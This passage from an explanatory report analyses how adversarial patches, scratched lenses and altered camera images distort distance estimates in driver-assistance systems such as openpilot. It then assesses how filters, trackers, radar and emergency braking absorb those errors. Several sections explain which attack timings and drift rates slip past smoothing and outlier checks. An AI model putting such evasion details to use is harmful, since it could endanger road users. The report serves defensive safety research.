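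With the filter, independent errors of 0.5 m in each frame cause a speed error of 0.37 m/s, compared with 14 m/s when the speed is calculated from two frames. A flickering patch that adds 6 m in every other frame causes an average error of 3 m, so the filtered distance settles about 3 m too far. The estimated closing speed swings by about 0.75 m/s either side of the true value.

If the measured gap suddenly becomes 6 m too long and stays that way, the estimated closing speed is wrong until the filter adjusts. The filter treats the jump as motion, so the estimate falls by up to 8.7 m/s, reaching its lowest point after 0.35 s and taking about 1.4 s to recover. At the lowest point, a car closing at 10 m/s appears to close at 1.3 m/s. Once the filter has adjusted, the 6 m error is a constant offset and no longer affects the closing speed.

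Heavier smoothing makes this dip shallower but longer. In a filter of this type, the false speed summed over time always equals the size of the jump, here 6 m. Some trackers reject any measurement too far from the prediction. They would ignore this jump at first and continue on the predicted path, but if the wrong distance persists, they may drop the car's track and start a new one at that distance.

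If the measured gap drifts away from the true one at 2 m/s, the error grows by 0.1 m per frame, far less than the ordinary flicker. After half a second the filter treats about 60% of the drift as real motion, and after one second 99%. The drift never adds more than 0.32 m to the difference between measurement and prediction, so a check for implausible measurements would not detect it. Smoothing therefore gives almost no protection against this kind of drift, which produces a lasting false speed.

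The effect also depends on when the attack begins. When a filter has just started, its estimate is still very uncertain, so its gains are high. Meng and Wang take the first measured distance as the starting gap. If the distance is already wrong when the car first comes into view, there is no jump for a later check to reject.

Smoothing delays the closing-speed estimate when the lead vehicle really does brake, which limits how much smoothing a designer can add as a defence. If the braking makes the closing speed rise by 6 m/s every second, the example filter's estimate settles 2.5 m/s below the true value, a lag of 0.42 s. Stein, Ferencz and Avni cite a 1992 Daimler-Benz study which estimated that an extra half second of warning would let drivers avoid about 60% of rear-end collisions.

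Meng and Wang reduce the lag by having the filter estimate acceleration as well. This generally makes the speed estimate more sensitive to noise. Their filter combined several measurements from each image. Without any attack, its speed error was about 10% at 10 m and 20% at around 20 m.

### An approaching car and a scratched cover

Attack studies usually report distance errors averaged over frames, so their results don't show how the error changes during an approach. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* shows this change in a test where the white SUV drove towards the two cameras. The researchers compared the distance estimates made through the scratched and clean covers in 2 m bins. The clean camera's estimate again serves as a proxy for the true distance.

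The scratches had little effect on the SUV's estimated distance except between about 15 and 30 m, and the shift was largest near 20 m. In the strongest case, with the depth network md4all by day, an SUV at 20 m appeared to be at about 26 m. With the same cover and the SUV's lights off, md4all's average shift over the whole approach was 0.1%, so the scratches needed a bright light to have an effect.

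The study does not report closing speeds, but they can be roughly calculated from its figures if the shift is assumed to be zero at 30 m and at 15 m. As the SUV's true distance falls 10 m, from 30 to 20 m, the estimate falls only 4 m, from 30 to 26 m, so the apparent closing speed averages 0.4 times the true one. Over the next 5 m, as the true distance falls from 20 to 15 m, the estimate falls 11 m, from 26 to 15 m, and the apparent speed averages 2.2 times the true one.

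At a true closing speed of 10 m/s, and with straight lines between these points, the unsmoothed estimates would be:

| True gap | Estimated gap | Estimated closing speed | True time to collision | Estimated time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 28 m | 4 m/s | 2.5 s | 7.0 s |
| Just over 20 m | 26 m | 4 m/s | 2.0 s | 6.5 s |
| Just under 20 m | 26 m | 22 m/s | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |
| 16 m | 17.2 m | 22 m/s | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |

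At 25 m, the estimated distance is only 12% too long, but the estimated time to collision is 2.8 times too long. Within 20 m, the SUV still seems too far away, but the estimated time to collision is too short. The brakes may therefore respond too late or too early, depending on how far away the SUV is when the planner decides whether to brake.

The Kalman filter in the example would smooth the switch but not remove the error. When the SUV is 20 m away, the filter's closing speed has fallen almost to 4 m/s. It stays below the true 10 m/s until the gap is about 17 m, and reaches about 14 m/s at 15 m. The lag prolongs the dangerous underestimate, which makes the car seem to have more time than it does, and reduces the later overestimate.

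These multiples depend on the distance error assumed at the ends of the range. If the SUV still appeared 1 m too far away at both 30 and 15 m, the multiples would be 0.5 and 2.0. The real curve is also rounded, so the speed would change more gradually than in the table.

At night the same network placed the SUV too near in this range, and the error was larger. The study reports a night-time shift of about 7 m but doesn't state the distance at which it occurred. If md4all placed the SUV at 13 m when it was really 20 m away, the gap would at first seem to shrink 1.7 times as fast as it really did. As the true distance then fell from 20 to 15 m, the gap would seem to grow from 13 to 15 m, and a planner that relied on the camera would treat the SUV as moving away when it was still approaching.

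The direct detector OVM3D's distance estimates also shifted at middle distances. By day, scratches designed to make the SUV seem nearer or farther did so. The "farther" curves also dipped near 27 m before recovering, which would add another swing in the estimated speed. At night, OVM3D failed to detect the SUV in some stretches, leaving the filter to continue with its last closing speed, which might already be wrong.

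## How large must the error be to change braking?

How large the error must be to change braking depends on when the car starts to brake. A car that starts braking early can tolerate a distance estimate that is 30% too long, while one that brakes at the last moment cannot. In simulations without safeguards, an attack that lengthened openpilot's estimate of the gap ended in a collision in every run. In separate tests on a real car, the same attack made the estimate 15 to 16 m too long on average, but the false distance was not used to control the car.

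### Stopping in time

A car needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop, where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 13.4 m/s (30 mph), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², it covers 6.7 m before the brakes act and 15.0 m while braking, 21.7 m in all.

Suppose a simple system adds a 5 m margin and brakes for a stationary obstacle when the estimated distance falls to 26.7 m. If it overestimates distances by 30%, the obstacle is actually 20.5 m away at that point. The car has about a metre too little room and hits the obstacle at about 3.7 m/s. The crash is mild because braking has already removed more than 90% of the car's kinetic energy. A 30% overestimate is realistic, since a scratched camera cover caused one that large at 20 m.

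Let D be the stopping distance, m the margin and k one plus the relative depth error. Braking starts at a real distance of (D + m)/k, so the car stops in time if k is no more than 1 + m/D. The largest harmless overestimate is therefore m/D, the margin as a share of the stopping distance. With the margin fixed at 5 m, that share shrinks quickly as speed rises:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Real distance when braking starts, 30% error | Result | Largest harmless overestimate |
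|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | 7.1 m | 9.3 m | Stops 2.2 m short of the obstacle | 71% |
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 21.7 m | 20.5 m | Hits at 3.7 m/s | 23% |
| 20.1 m/s (45 mph) | 43.7 m | 37.5 m | Hits at 8.7 m/s | 11% |
| 26.8 m/s (60 mph) | 73.3 m | 60.2 m | Hits at 12.5 m/s | 7% |

The margin matters as much as the speed. With the same 30% error, a car travelling at 13.4 m/s hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s if there is no margin and at 6.4 m/s if the margin is 2 m. With a 6.5 m margin the car just stops in time, and with 10 m it stops 2.7 m short of the obstacle.

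The error must also be present at the right moment. At 13.4 m/s, a car covers a 5 m margin in 0.37 s, or about seven camera frames at 20 frames a second. An error that disappears while the obstacle is still 30 m away has no effect on this system. An error that lasts until the obstacle is 23 m away delays braking, but the car still stops 1.3 m short of the obstacle. If the error lasts until 20 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

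### Rules that brake earlier at higher speed

AEB systems often use the time to collision instead of a fixed distance. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates one that applies 90% of full braking when the time to collision in seconds falls below v/3.8, where v is speed in m/s. It applies 95% below v/5.8 and full braking below v/9.8.

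For a stationary obstacle, the first stage begins at a distance of v²/3.8, which is 47 m at 13.4 m/s. With the delay and deceleration from the earlier example, the car needs only 21.7 m to stop, so the estimated distance could be more than twice the true distance before the car failed to stop in time. Both the trigger distance and most of the stopping distance grow with the square of the speed, so the tolerance does not shrink at high speed, as it would with a fixed margin. With a 30% overestimate, the car still stops in time at any speed above about 4 m/s. These figures assume that the closing speed is correct, and a closing speed that is also 30% too high would cancel the error.

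Such an early trigger causes unwanted braking. At 13.4 m/s, this rule brakes hard 3.5 s before a collision, when many drivers would still expect to brake or steer for themselves. A rule that triggers later annoys drivers less but tolerates only smaller errors.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues used almost the same rule in their study of attacks on cruise control, but they give the first threshold as v/2.8. That is probably a misprint, because above about 18.5 m/s the car would start braking before the collision warning, and their test car starts at 26.8 m/s. They checked their AEB with scenarios based on UN Regulation No. 152, which sets approval requirements for emergency braking in cars. In three scenarios the car approached a stationary vehicle, at 20, 42 and 58 km/h. In two others it drove at 30 and 58 km/h towards a vehicle moving at 20 km/h. It avoided a collision in all 100 repeats of each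 scenario. None of these tests involved tampering with the distance estimate, so they do not show how large an error the AEB would tolerate.

### Too far and too near

Overestimates and underestimates of the same size have very different effects. If the simple system underestimates distances by 30%, it brakes when the obstacle is 38 m away instead of 26.7 m, so the car stops early and hits nothing in front of it.

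An underestimate of distance does more harm when there was no reason to brake. Suppose two cars travel at 13.4 m/s, one second apart, and the first brakes at 3.5 m/s² because it underestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The gap shrinks from 13.4 m to 2.5 m if the driver behind takes 2.5 s to react, the average that Zhou and colleagues assume. If the first car is still braking, the second will hit it at a relative speed of about 8 m/s, even if the second driver then brakes at 6 m/s².

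If the false braking lasts one second, the same driver avoids the crash with about 5 m to spare. A driver who reacts within one second avoids the crash even if the braking continues. The risk from an underestimate therefore depends on how long the error lasts and how quickly the driver behind reacts, information the attacked car's software may not have.

Openpilot can brake needlessly even without an attack. In attack-free tests by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, it slowed the car from 21.7 to 9.6 m/s in 4.7 s as the car caught up with a vehicle travelling at a steady 13.4 m/s. They warn that braking so far below the other vehicle's speed could cause rear-end collisions in dense traffic. They did not measure that risk, because they counted only collisions in front or to the side and departures from the lane.

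Overestimating distance is more dangerous for the attacked car than underestimating it, because an overestimate can put the car on course to hit the vehicle ahead. With cruise control, an overestimate can make the car accelerate rather than just brake late.

### How openpilot turns a distance into acceleration

Openpilot's network outputs a confidence that there is a lead vehicle, along with the vehicle's distance, speed and acceleration. The planner then calculates a safe gap. Guo, Dipalma and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, give the formula for version 0.8.3. If v is the car's own speed and u the lead vehicle's speed, both in m/s, the safe gap in metres is

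1.8(2v − u) + (v² − u²)/19.6 + 4

When both vehicles travel at speed v, this formula reduces to 1.8v + 4, which gives 28 m at 13.4 m/s and 52 m at 26.8 m/s. The 4 m is the gap that remains when both vehicles have stopped. Later versions use a different formula, but this one illustrates how the error affects braking.

The planner plans a smooth series of accelerations to match the lead vehicle's speed and reach the safe gap. It follows only the start of this plan before calculating a new one from newer estimates. If the estimated gap is longer than the safe gap and the car is below its set speed, the car accelerates. If the confidence falls below 0.5, the planner ignores the lead vehicle and the car accelerates towards its set speed. Losing the lead vehicle is worse than placing it too far away because, according to Guo and colleagues, the planner limits acceleration more when it has a lead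 vehicle, even a distant one.

A distance error alone often makes the car follow too closely without hitting anything. At 13.4 m/s, the safe gap is 28 m. A camera-only system that overestimated distances by 30% would settle at a real gap of 21.6 m, which it would estimate as 28 m. If it always overestimated them by 10 m, it would settle at about 18 m. In both cases, the car has less room to stop if the lead vehicle brakes hard.

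A constant error causes a collision by itself only if it is larger than the whole safe gap, which is 28 m at 13.4 m/s but only 8 m in traffic moving at 5 mph. When the lead vehicle stops, an error of more than 4 m is enough, because the planner then aims to stop beyond that vehicle's rear bumper. A 30% overestimate of distance is much less harmful in this case, because the error shrinks with the gap and the car would still stop 3.1 m away.

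Errors in the lead vehicle's estimated speed also change the calculated safe gap. If both vehicles travel at 13.4 m/s but the network overestimates the lead vehicle's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated gap falls from 28.1 to 21.6 m. This initially affects the planner in the same way as overestimating the distance by 6.5 m.

Openpilot also limits how quickly a false gap can cause a crash. Comma.ai's *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* caps acceleration in the ordinary cruise-control mode at 1.6 m/s² from a standstill, 1.2 at 10 m/s, 0.8 at 25 m/s and 0.6 at 40 m/s. A car following 28 m behind another vehicle at 13.4 m/s would take about 7 s to reach it when accelerating as hard as these caps allow. It would hit the vehicle at a relative speed of roughly 7 m/s, if the set speed were high enough. The false estimate would have to last well over a hundred frames.

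Chen, Xiao and colleagues describe a separate check that limits the commands sent to the car to 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of braking. According to openpilot's documentation page *Safety*, such limits are meant to keep the car from changing its motion too quickly for the driver to react. Because the braking limit is higher, an underestimate of distance can change the car's speed faster than an overestimate can.

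### A patch on a truck

Zhou, Chen and colleagues cite the earlier physical attack on a production system that Guo, Sato and colleagues (2023) carried out in *Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. The workshop version of that work describes one simulated run in detail. A car controlled by openpilot followed a truck with a patch on its back as the truck slowed from 40 mph to a stop. Without the patch, the car stopped about 4 m behind the truck.

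With the patch, the network began to fail when the gap was 22.5 m. The car started to accelerate 2.5 s later and hit the truck 7.1 s after that. For about two seconds in between, the network detected the truck again and the car slowed, but not by much, because the estimated distance was still far too long.

This run shows why Guo and colleagues attacked both the detection and the distance. The detection attack produced the strong acceleration, and the distance attack kept the car from recovering when detection returned. The system was a real product, but the truck, patch and road were simulated.

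### Every run ended in a collision

Zhou, Chen and colleagues ran openpilot 0.8.9 in the driving simulator CARLA. The car started at 60 mph, 75 m behind a lead vehicle. The lead vehicle drove at a steady 35 or 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph, or sped up from 35 to 50 mph. The attack software changed pixels on the lead vehicle in each camera image to make its estimated distance as long as possible without sudden jumps.

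It became active only when the car, at its current speed, was within 2 to 3 s of the lead vehicle and was the faster of the two. By the older formula, openpilot's normal gap at 35 to 50 mph is about 2 s, so the gap condition would hold most of the time once the car has caught up.

They compared this attack with three weaker ones, in 1,000 runs each and without safeguards:

| Timing of the attack | Change to the image | Runs with a collision |
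|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the driving situation | Optimised, carrying over the result from the previous frame | 100% |
| Chosen from the driving situation | Standard optimisation method, limited to five steps per frame | 53.4% |
| Random | Optimised, carrying over the result from the previous frame | 3.5% |
| Chosen from the driving situation | Random | 0.7% |

The last row shows that merely disturbing the image has almost no effect. The second row shows that even an optimised change can fail if the attacker has too little time to compute it.

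The 3.5% is harder to interpret because the random attacks, which lasted 0.5 to 2.5 s, differed in length as well as timing. A car that has settled behind the lead vehicle and then accelerates at 2 m/s² for 2.5 s gains only about 6 m, too little to close a gap of 30 m or more. Such a short attack is dangerous mainly while the car is still catching up. A car doing 60 mph behind a vehicle doing 35 mph closes 28 m in 2.5 s. But the random attacks started between 5 and 40 s into the run, and by then the car would often have slowed down. The low rate may therefore be due as much to the attacks being short as to their being badly timed.

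Zhou and colleagues also report that distance errors above 10 m triggered sudden acceleration and led to collisions in their simulations. This is the closest thing to a published threshold, but they mention it only in passing and don't report collision rates by error size. The 10 m figure is also not a sharp limit, since errors ranged from 9.8 to 14.3 m when they varied the weather and lighting, and every run still ended in a collision.

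A 10 m threshold is unlikely to hold at other speeds, because under the older formula 10 m is more than the whole safe gap at 5 mph but less than a fifth of it at 60 mph.

### The same result with a newer version

Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested openpilot 0.9.7 in another simulator, MetaDrive. They added errors directly to the network's distance output rather than attacking the image. The errors, based on the results of Zhou and colleagues, were 10 m when the lead vehicle was within 80 m, 15 m within 25 m and 38 m within 20 m. All 120 runs without safeguards ended in an accident. In 82.5% of them the car hit the vehicle ahead, and in the rest it left its lane or hit a vehicle to the side.

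The size of the errors explains this result. With these additions, the estimated gap never falls below 35 m, however close the car is. Without an attack, the car followed at average distances of 24 to 30 m in the six scenarios. The estimate was therefore always longer than the planner's target gap, so the car could not settle at any distance. The network also stopped detecting the lead vehicle at very short range, around 2 m in one example, which made the car accelerate again.

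This test confirms that a newer planner acts on a large false distance. It does not show that 10 m is enough, because every car that came close received an error of 15 m and then 38 m. The errors raised Openpilot's accident rate to 100%, from 10% (12 of 120 runs) without an attack. Ten of those 12 accidents happened in a scenario where the lead vehicle suddenly braked to a stop.

### Readings from a real car

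Zhou, Chen and colleagues also installed their attack on a 2020 Lexus NX fitted with comma.ai's hardware. They parked it 10 to 50 m behind another car, in steps of 5 m, and read the estimated distance from the screen. The attack made the estimate 16.2 m too long on average.

They then drove the four scenarios on a road with two copies of the network running side by side, one using the ordinary camera image and the other using the altered one. The altered image raised the estimated distance by an average of 15.3 m.

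Both averages are above 10 m, so the researchers concluded that the attack would probably cause a collision. The readings do not show this, because the parked car could not react and, in the road test, the altered image went only to the duplicate network, so the false distance did not affect the car's speed. In a real attack, the lead vehicle would look larger as the car moved closer, and the error would change. In their only crash with a real car, AEB was switched on and the car hit a mock vehicle.

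An average also hides how the error varies with distance, which matters for braking. In recorded highway videos, Zhou and colleagues found the largest errors at short range. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same attack on videos from the same collection and got quite different numbers:

| Estimated gap without the attack | Mean error, Zhou and colleagues | Mean error, Chen and colleagues | Mean error with random noise, Chen and colleagues |
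|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 18.65 m | 29.62 m | 0.30 m |
| 20 to 40 m | 16.15 m | 6.73 m | 0.01 m |
| 40 to 60 m | 14.52 m | 6.42 m | 0.03 m |
| 60 to 80 m | 8.65 m | 6.83 m | 0.14 m |

In both sets of results, the attack works best within 20 m, where the lead vehicle fills more of the image. From 20 to 60 m, where a car normally follows on a highway, one set of errors is well above 10 m and the other well below. Even the strongest attack Chen, Wang and colleagues tried, a standard optimisation method, caused an average error of only 8.1 to 8.5 m beyond 20 m. Different clips or a different version of the network could explain the gap. If the lower figures are typical, the attack might do little until something else, such as a braking lead vehicle, has brought the car within 20 m. The truck run followed that pattern.

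The errors in the table also seem too small to cause a collision through distance errors alone. At 35 mph, the older formula gives a safe gap of 32 m. With an error of 18.65 m, the car should settle about 13 m behind the lead vehicle. Since all the simulated cars crashed, the errors in the simulation were probably larger at close range, or the attack also raised the lead vehicle's estimated speed.

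### How far the result carries over

In the experiments by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, the attacker altered the camera stream inside the car's software. The researchers suggest that an attacker could instead use a projector or a screen on the vehicle ahead, but they tested neither. A printed patch or a scratched lens stays the same from frame to frame, so it may not keep the error large for the several seconds that a crash requires.

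Openpilot's network also outputs the lead vehicle's distance directly, with no depth map, point cloud or 3D box in between. The collision rates therefore show how a planner reacts to a wrong distance, but not whether an error in a depth map would reach the planner. In a pseudo-LiDAR system, the detector might fail to detect the vehicle, which could be worse, or return a box with a smaller error.

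The software is also old. Version 0.8.9 predates the 0.9 series, which comma.ai developed for three years before releasing *openpilot 0.10* in 2025. In that release, the default driving mode still controls speed with a conventional rule based on the lead vehicle, so a false lead distance should still matter. In the optional Experimental mode, the network chooses how the car speeds up and slows down instead of using such a rule. According to *openpilot 0.11*, people who use the test builds now prefer that mode. There, an altered image could change the planned motion even if the estimated lead distance were correct, or leave the motion unchanged even if the distance were wrong.

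## Which safeguards absorb the error?

In simulations with openpilot, the most effective safeguard against a false distance estimate was automatic emergency braking (AEB) with its own source of distance data. It prevented every accident in one study but only about half of the collisions in another. AEB that relied on the attacked camera prevented few collisions or none. Most of the other safeguards either replace the error with a milder one or give something else time to act.

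### Carrying a lost car forward

A tracker keeps a car on its list for a while after the detector stops reporting it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that a tracker usually starts a track once the detector has found an object for about 0.2 s (6 frames at 30 frames per second) and deletes it after about 2 s (60 frames) without a match. During those 2 s, the tracker assumes the object keeps moving at its last estimated velocity. An attack that only hides a car must therefore work for 60 frames in a row to get the track deleted. If it has a 98% chance of success in each frame, independent of the others, it has only a 30% chance of lasting through any given two-second period.

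The printed patch that Cheng and colleagues tested on the road might outlast such a tracker, but only if it hid the car for two seconds without a break. Neighbouring frames look alike, so misses may come in long runs, which would make an unbroken two seconds more likely than one would expect from the 30%.

Two seconds may in any case be too short for the car to stop. A car travelling at 13.4 m/s takes 2.7 s to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay. If the detector loses a stationary obstacle just as the system decides to brake, the track ends while the car is still travelling at 4.4 m/s. The tracker can compensate for the loss only if the car keeps braking after the track ends.

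A shifted box can do more damage than a missing one. Jia and colleagues removed a car's real box and added a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same car. This gave the track a false sideways velocity. When the detector recovered, the real car no longer matched its old track. A new track took 0.2 s to start, and the old one could keep drifting for two seconds. In 20 clips from a driving dataset, altering three frames this way succeeded almost every time, while hiding the car for three frames succeeded at most a quarter of the time. They tested only sideways shifts in the image, not false distances, but a false distance can give a track the wrong closing speed in much the same way.

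Errors that grow steadily can also pass through the tracker. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a vehicle that looked different as the viewing angle changed. The pattern shifted the vehicle's detected 3D box by 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 m in three successive frames. The vehicle seemed to be moving into the attacked car's path, so that car braked hard unnecessarily.

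### Limits on acceleration

Openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking slow the car's response to the false distance but don't correct it. The delay helps only if the driver or automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervenes in the extra time.

Suppose a false distance makes a car accelerate at the 2 m/s² limit when it is 28 m behind a vehicle that keeps a steady speed. After 2.5 s, the car has gained 6 m and is closing at 5 m/s. A driver who then brakes at 6 m/s² needs another 2 m to match speeds, which leaves a gap of about 20 m. If the limit were 4 m/s², the same driver would end up only 7 m behind.

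Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested the limits by bypassing the camera and sending acceleration commands that stayed within them. With AEB off, 81.9% of runs ended in a collision, even though a simulated driver could intervene.

### A 2D detector in the camera image

A system that runs a 2D detector alongside the depth map can detect a car that has vanished from the point cloud. Cheng and colleagues suggest combining the two, but explain that this would not defeat their patch because a 2D box shows the car's direction and its size in the image, not its distance. If the system takes the distance from the depth map, it will still put the car in the wrong place. That is usually less dangerous than missing the car entirely, because the planner has an obstacle to brake for.

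Software can detect a large depth error by calculating the car's height from its box in the image and its estimated distance. If the depth map places a 1.5 m tall car at 14 m instead of 7 m, the calculated height is 3 m, which is implausible for a car. A 30% overestimate of the distance gives 1.95 m, which could be a van, so the check catches only gross errors. It also fails against an attack that uses a lens to shrink the car's image, because the box shrinks as the estimated distance grows and the calculated height stays at 1.5 m.

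The 2D detector also has to withstand the attack. When Zhang, Zhou and Yin altered a car's surface only to change its estimated depth, 2D detectors lost just 5.6% of their AP. But in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, scratches designed for a depth network made 3D detectors miss up to half of the cars. The study did not test 2D detectors, but a streak bright enough to hide a car from a 3D detector may well hide it from a 2D detector too.

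### A second camera

Two cameras side by side can measure distance by triangulation. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If the shift is d pixels and the cameras are a distance B apart, the distance to the point is

z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels. This does not depend on a guess about the size of the object, so a second view might seem enough to defeat an attack on a depth network.

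*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* includes a small test of this idea. The researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of an Intel RealSense stereo camera and left the other clean. Where the scratch produced a streak, the system reported a continuous surface about 2 m away, when the true surface was 21 m away.

The streak appears in only one image, so the software probably matched it to something else in the other. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 10 cm apart, a point 21 m away shifts by about 5 pixels between the images, and a point 2 m away shifts by 50. A match that is off by about 45 pixels would produce an error of this size.

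This was a single scene with no detector or planner attached, and the error would cause needless braking rather than a collision. Still, it shows that one clean view is not always enough. The second camera helps only if the software either notices that the two images disagree and discards the affected region, or makes a separate estimate from each camera and compares them.

A printed patch on the vehicle ahead, by contrast, appears to both cameras on the same real surface, so matching their images should give the correct distance. If the software instead estimates distance from each camera separately, the patch can mislead both estimates, and they might agree on the wrong distance. The attacks a second camera protects against therefore depend on how the software uses it.

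### Radar and laser ranging

Radar and laser scanners measure distance with their own signals, so a scratched camera lens or altered pixels cannot change their readings. According to *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026), a laser scanner for cars is accurate to centimetres beyond 100 m but costs $500 to $5,000. A radar costs $100 to $300, but it measures direction less precisely and has trouble distinguishing stationary objects. Radar may therefore help least when a car has stopped in the lane ahead.

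The software must also give the correct measurement enough weight. Zhou and colleagues added a simulated radar to openpilot and combined its readings with the camera's estimate. In the later part of their example run without an attack, the combined distance was usually within about 0.8 m of the true distance. Under attack, the radar reduced the error but did not prevent a collision. They do not report a collision rate for this test.

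Radar can shrink the camera's error but not remove it, partly because the combined distance is a weighted average. If the camera's weight is w and its error is e, the camera adds w × e to the combined error. Averaging over time doesn't help, because the filter is designed for errors that cancel out and the attack always pushes the distance in the same direction.

Even without other safeguards, a weighted average of the radar and camera estimates should have absorbed most of the error. Suppose the radar's random error is 0.5 m and the camera's is 2 m. The standard weighting then gives the camera a weight of about 6%, so a camera error of 15 m shifts the combined estimate by about 0.9 m. Zhou and colleagues associate sudden acceleration with combined errors above 10 m, which would require a camera weight of more than two thirds. They note that some production systems give the camera more weight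 than the radar.

They also suggest that Kalman filters are vulnerable to errors smaller than one standard deviation of the expected noise. This explanation fits poorly with camera errors of 15 m, because a filter tuned for camera noise that large would give the camera almost no weight compared with a radar.

Another possible cause is matching, the step in which the software decides whether two measurements belong to the same vehicle before combining them. If the camera places the lead vehicle at 35 m and the radar at 20 m, the software may treat the radar reading as a different object and use the camera alone. A large error could then get through more easily than a small one. The study does not report how often openpilot rejected the radar reading, so its results cannot distinguish this cause from a high camera weight.

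A planner could instead use the nearer of the two distances. That would absorb any overestimate by the camera as long as the radar detected the vehicle, but the planner would still act on every underestimate and brake needlessly more often.

### Emergency braking with and without its own sensor

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can absorb the error only if it gets a correct distance and closing speed from a source the attack has not reached, and triggers early enough for the brakes to stop the car. Zhou and colleagues looked up ten openpilot-compatible car models and found that seven use both camera and radar for AEB. Installing openpilot disables the factory AEB on some cars.

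They repeated their attack on cruise control with a simulated driver, openpilot's command limits and three versions of AEB:

| AEB in the simulation | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Off | 82.6% |
| On, using the attacked camera | 82.6% |
| On, using a separate camera that the attack did not reach | 48.7% |

The two baseline attacks, random changes and a standard optimisation method, caused no collisions in any version. Both were weaker to begin with, and the simulated driver could notice their changes to the image more easily.

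AEB that used the attacked camera made no measurable difference. It calculates the time to collision from the same false values as cruise control, so it detects no emergency. Zhou and colleagues describe their simulated AEB as using both camera and radar. If the radar was active in these runs, it didn't help either.

With a separate camera, AEB intervened in every run, but the car crashed in almost half of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how gradually the attack works. AEB brakes only when the time to collision is short, and a car that closes slowly on the vehicle ahead has a long time to collision until it is very close. At 13.4 m/s, a rule that brakes 3.5 s before a collision starts at a gap of 17.5 m if the car is closing at 5 m/s, but at only 3.5 m if it is closing at 1 m/s. That leaves little room if the vehicle ahead then slows down.

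The delay alone does not explain the crashes, because a car closing slowly on another vehicle needs little room to brake. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, it needs a gap of only about 0.6 m to match the other vehicle's speed, including a half-second delay. AEB with a correct distance estimate should therefore have avoided most of these collisions.

The AEB in the simulation may have triggered later than the published formula implies. When a run starts with the car at 60 mph, 75 m behind a vehicle travelling at 35 mph, the time to collision is 6.7 s. The formula gives a threshold of 9.6 s at 60 mph, or 7.1 s if it contains the misprint suspected earlier, so AEB would have braked at once under either threshold. But Zhou and colleagues calibrated the safeguards to avoid false alarms, which suggests a later trigger.

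A related experiment casts further doubt on the 48.7%. The researchers recorded the acceleration commands that their attack produced and replayed them without altering the image. AEB again had the correct distance and the car received the same commands, but only 34.5% of runs ended in a collision. They explain that AEB reacted earlier in the replay because the attack no longer affected it, but the attack should not have affected AEB with the separate camera either.

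### Every accident prevented

Chen, Xiao and colleagues got a more favourable result with a newer version of openpilot. They tested it in six situations, including a lead vehicle that suddenly stops and another car that cuts in. The openpilot car started 60 or 230 m behind the lead vehicle and approached at 50 mph. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 120 runs per set of safeguards. Without safeguards, all 120 runs with the false distance ended in an accident.

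| Safeguards | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% |
| Driver, command limits and AEB with the false distance | 50.8% |
| AEB with the false distance | 19.2% |
| AEB with the correct distance | 100% |
| Driver, command limits and AEB with the correct distance | 100% |
| Learned controller with correct sensor data | 32.5% |

With the command limits, the driver succeeded in only six more runs out of 120, which could be chance. The learned controller took over when its own commands differed too much from openpilot's. It prevented nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead, but it steered badly and caused new accidents in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

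AEB prevented some accidents even with the false distance, probably because Chen and colleagues altered only the distance and left the closing speed correct. Their errors kept the estimated gap above 35 m, but the time to collision can still be short if the gap closes fast enough. At 20 m/s, AEB starts to brake when the time to collision falls to 5.3 s, so it would respond to a vehicle that seemed 38 m away if the gap was closing at more than 7.2 m/s. The attack by Zhou and colleagues changed the image, so it could affect the estimated closing speed too.

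The perfect result for AEB with the correct distance fits the stopping distances better than the 48.7% does. But it assumes a distance source that the attack cannot affect, and which sensors qualify depends on the attack. A second camera qualifies if the attacker has changed openpilot's software or scratched only the first lens, but not if there is a patch on the vehicle ahead, which is the attack Chen and colleagues set out to represent. For their result to apply, AEB would need radar, a laser scanner or another source that the patch does not mislead.

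AEB that relies on openpilot's camera has a further problem at very short range. In Chen and colleagues' example, openpilot stopped detecting the lead vehicle at about 2 m, so AEB would have been unable to calculate a time to collision. One reason may be that the point where the vehicle meets the road is outside the image. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that point is 750 pixels below the horizon when the vehicle is 2 m away. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the last 2 m take 0.4 s, so a tracker could keep estimating the distance for that long if it already had a correct distance and speed.

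Slippery roads reduced the safeguards' effectiveness only modestly. When Chen and colleagues cut friction by three quarters, the prevention rate with the driver, the command limits and AEB using the false distance fell from 50.8% to 43.3%. These safeguards were apparently limited more by whether and when they reacted than by how hard the car could brake.

Real AEB is less reliable than the simulated version. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026) that AEB is now standard on almost all new cars and light trucks. But in its preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA has proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to meet a stricter standard and is asking for data on false braking.

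### The driver

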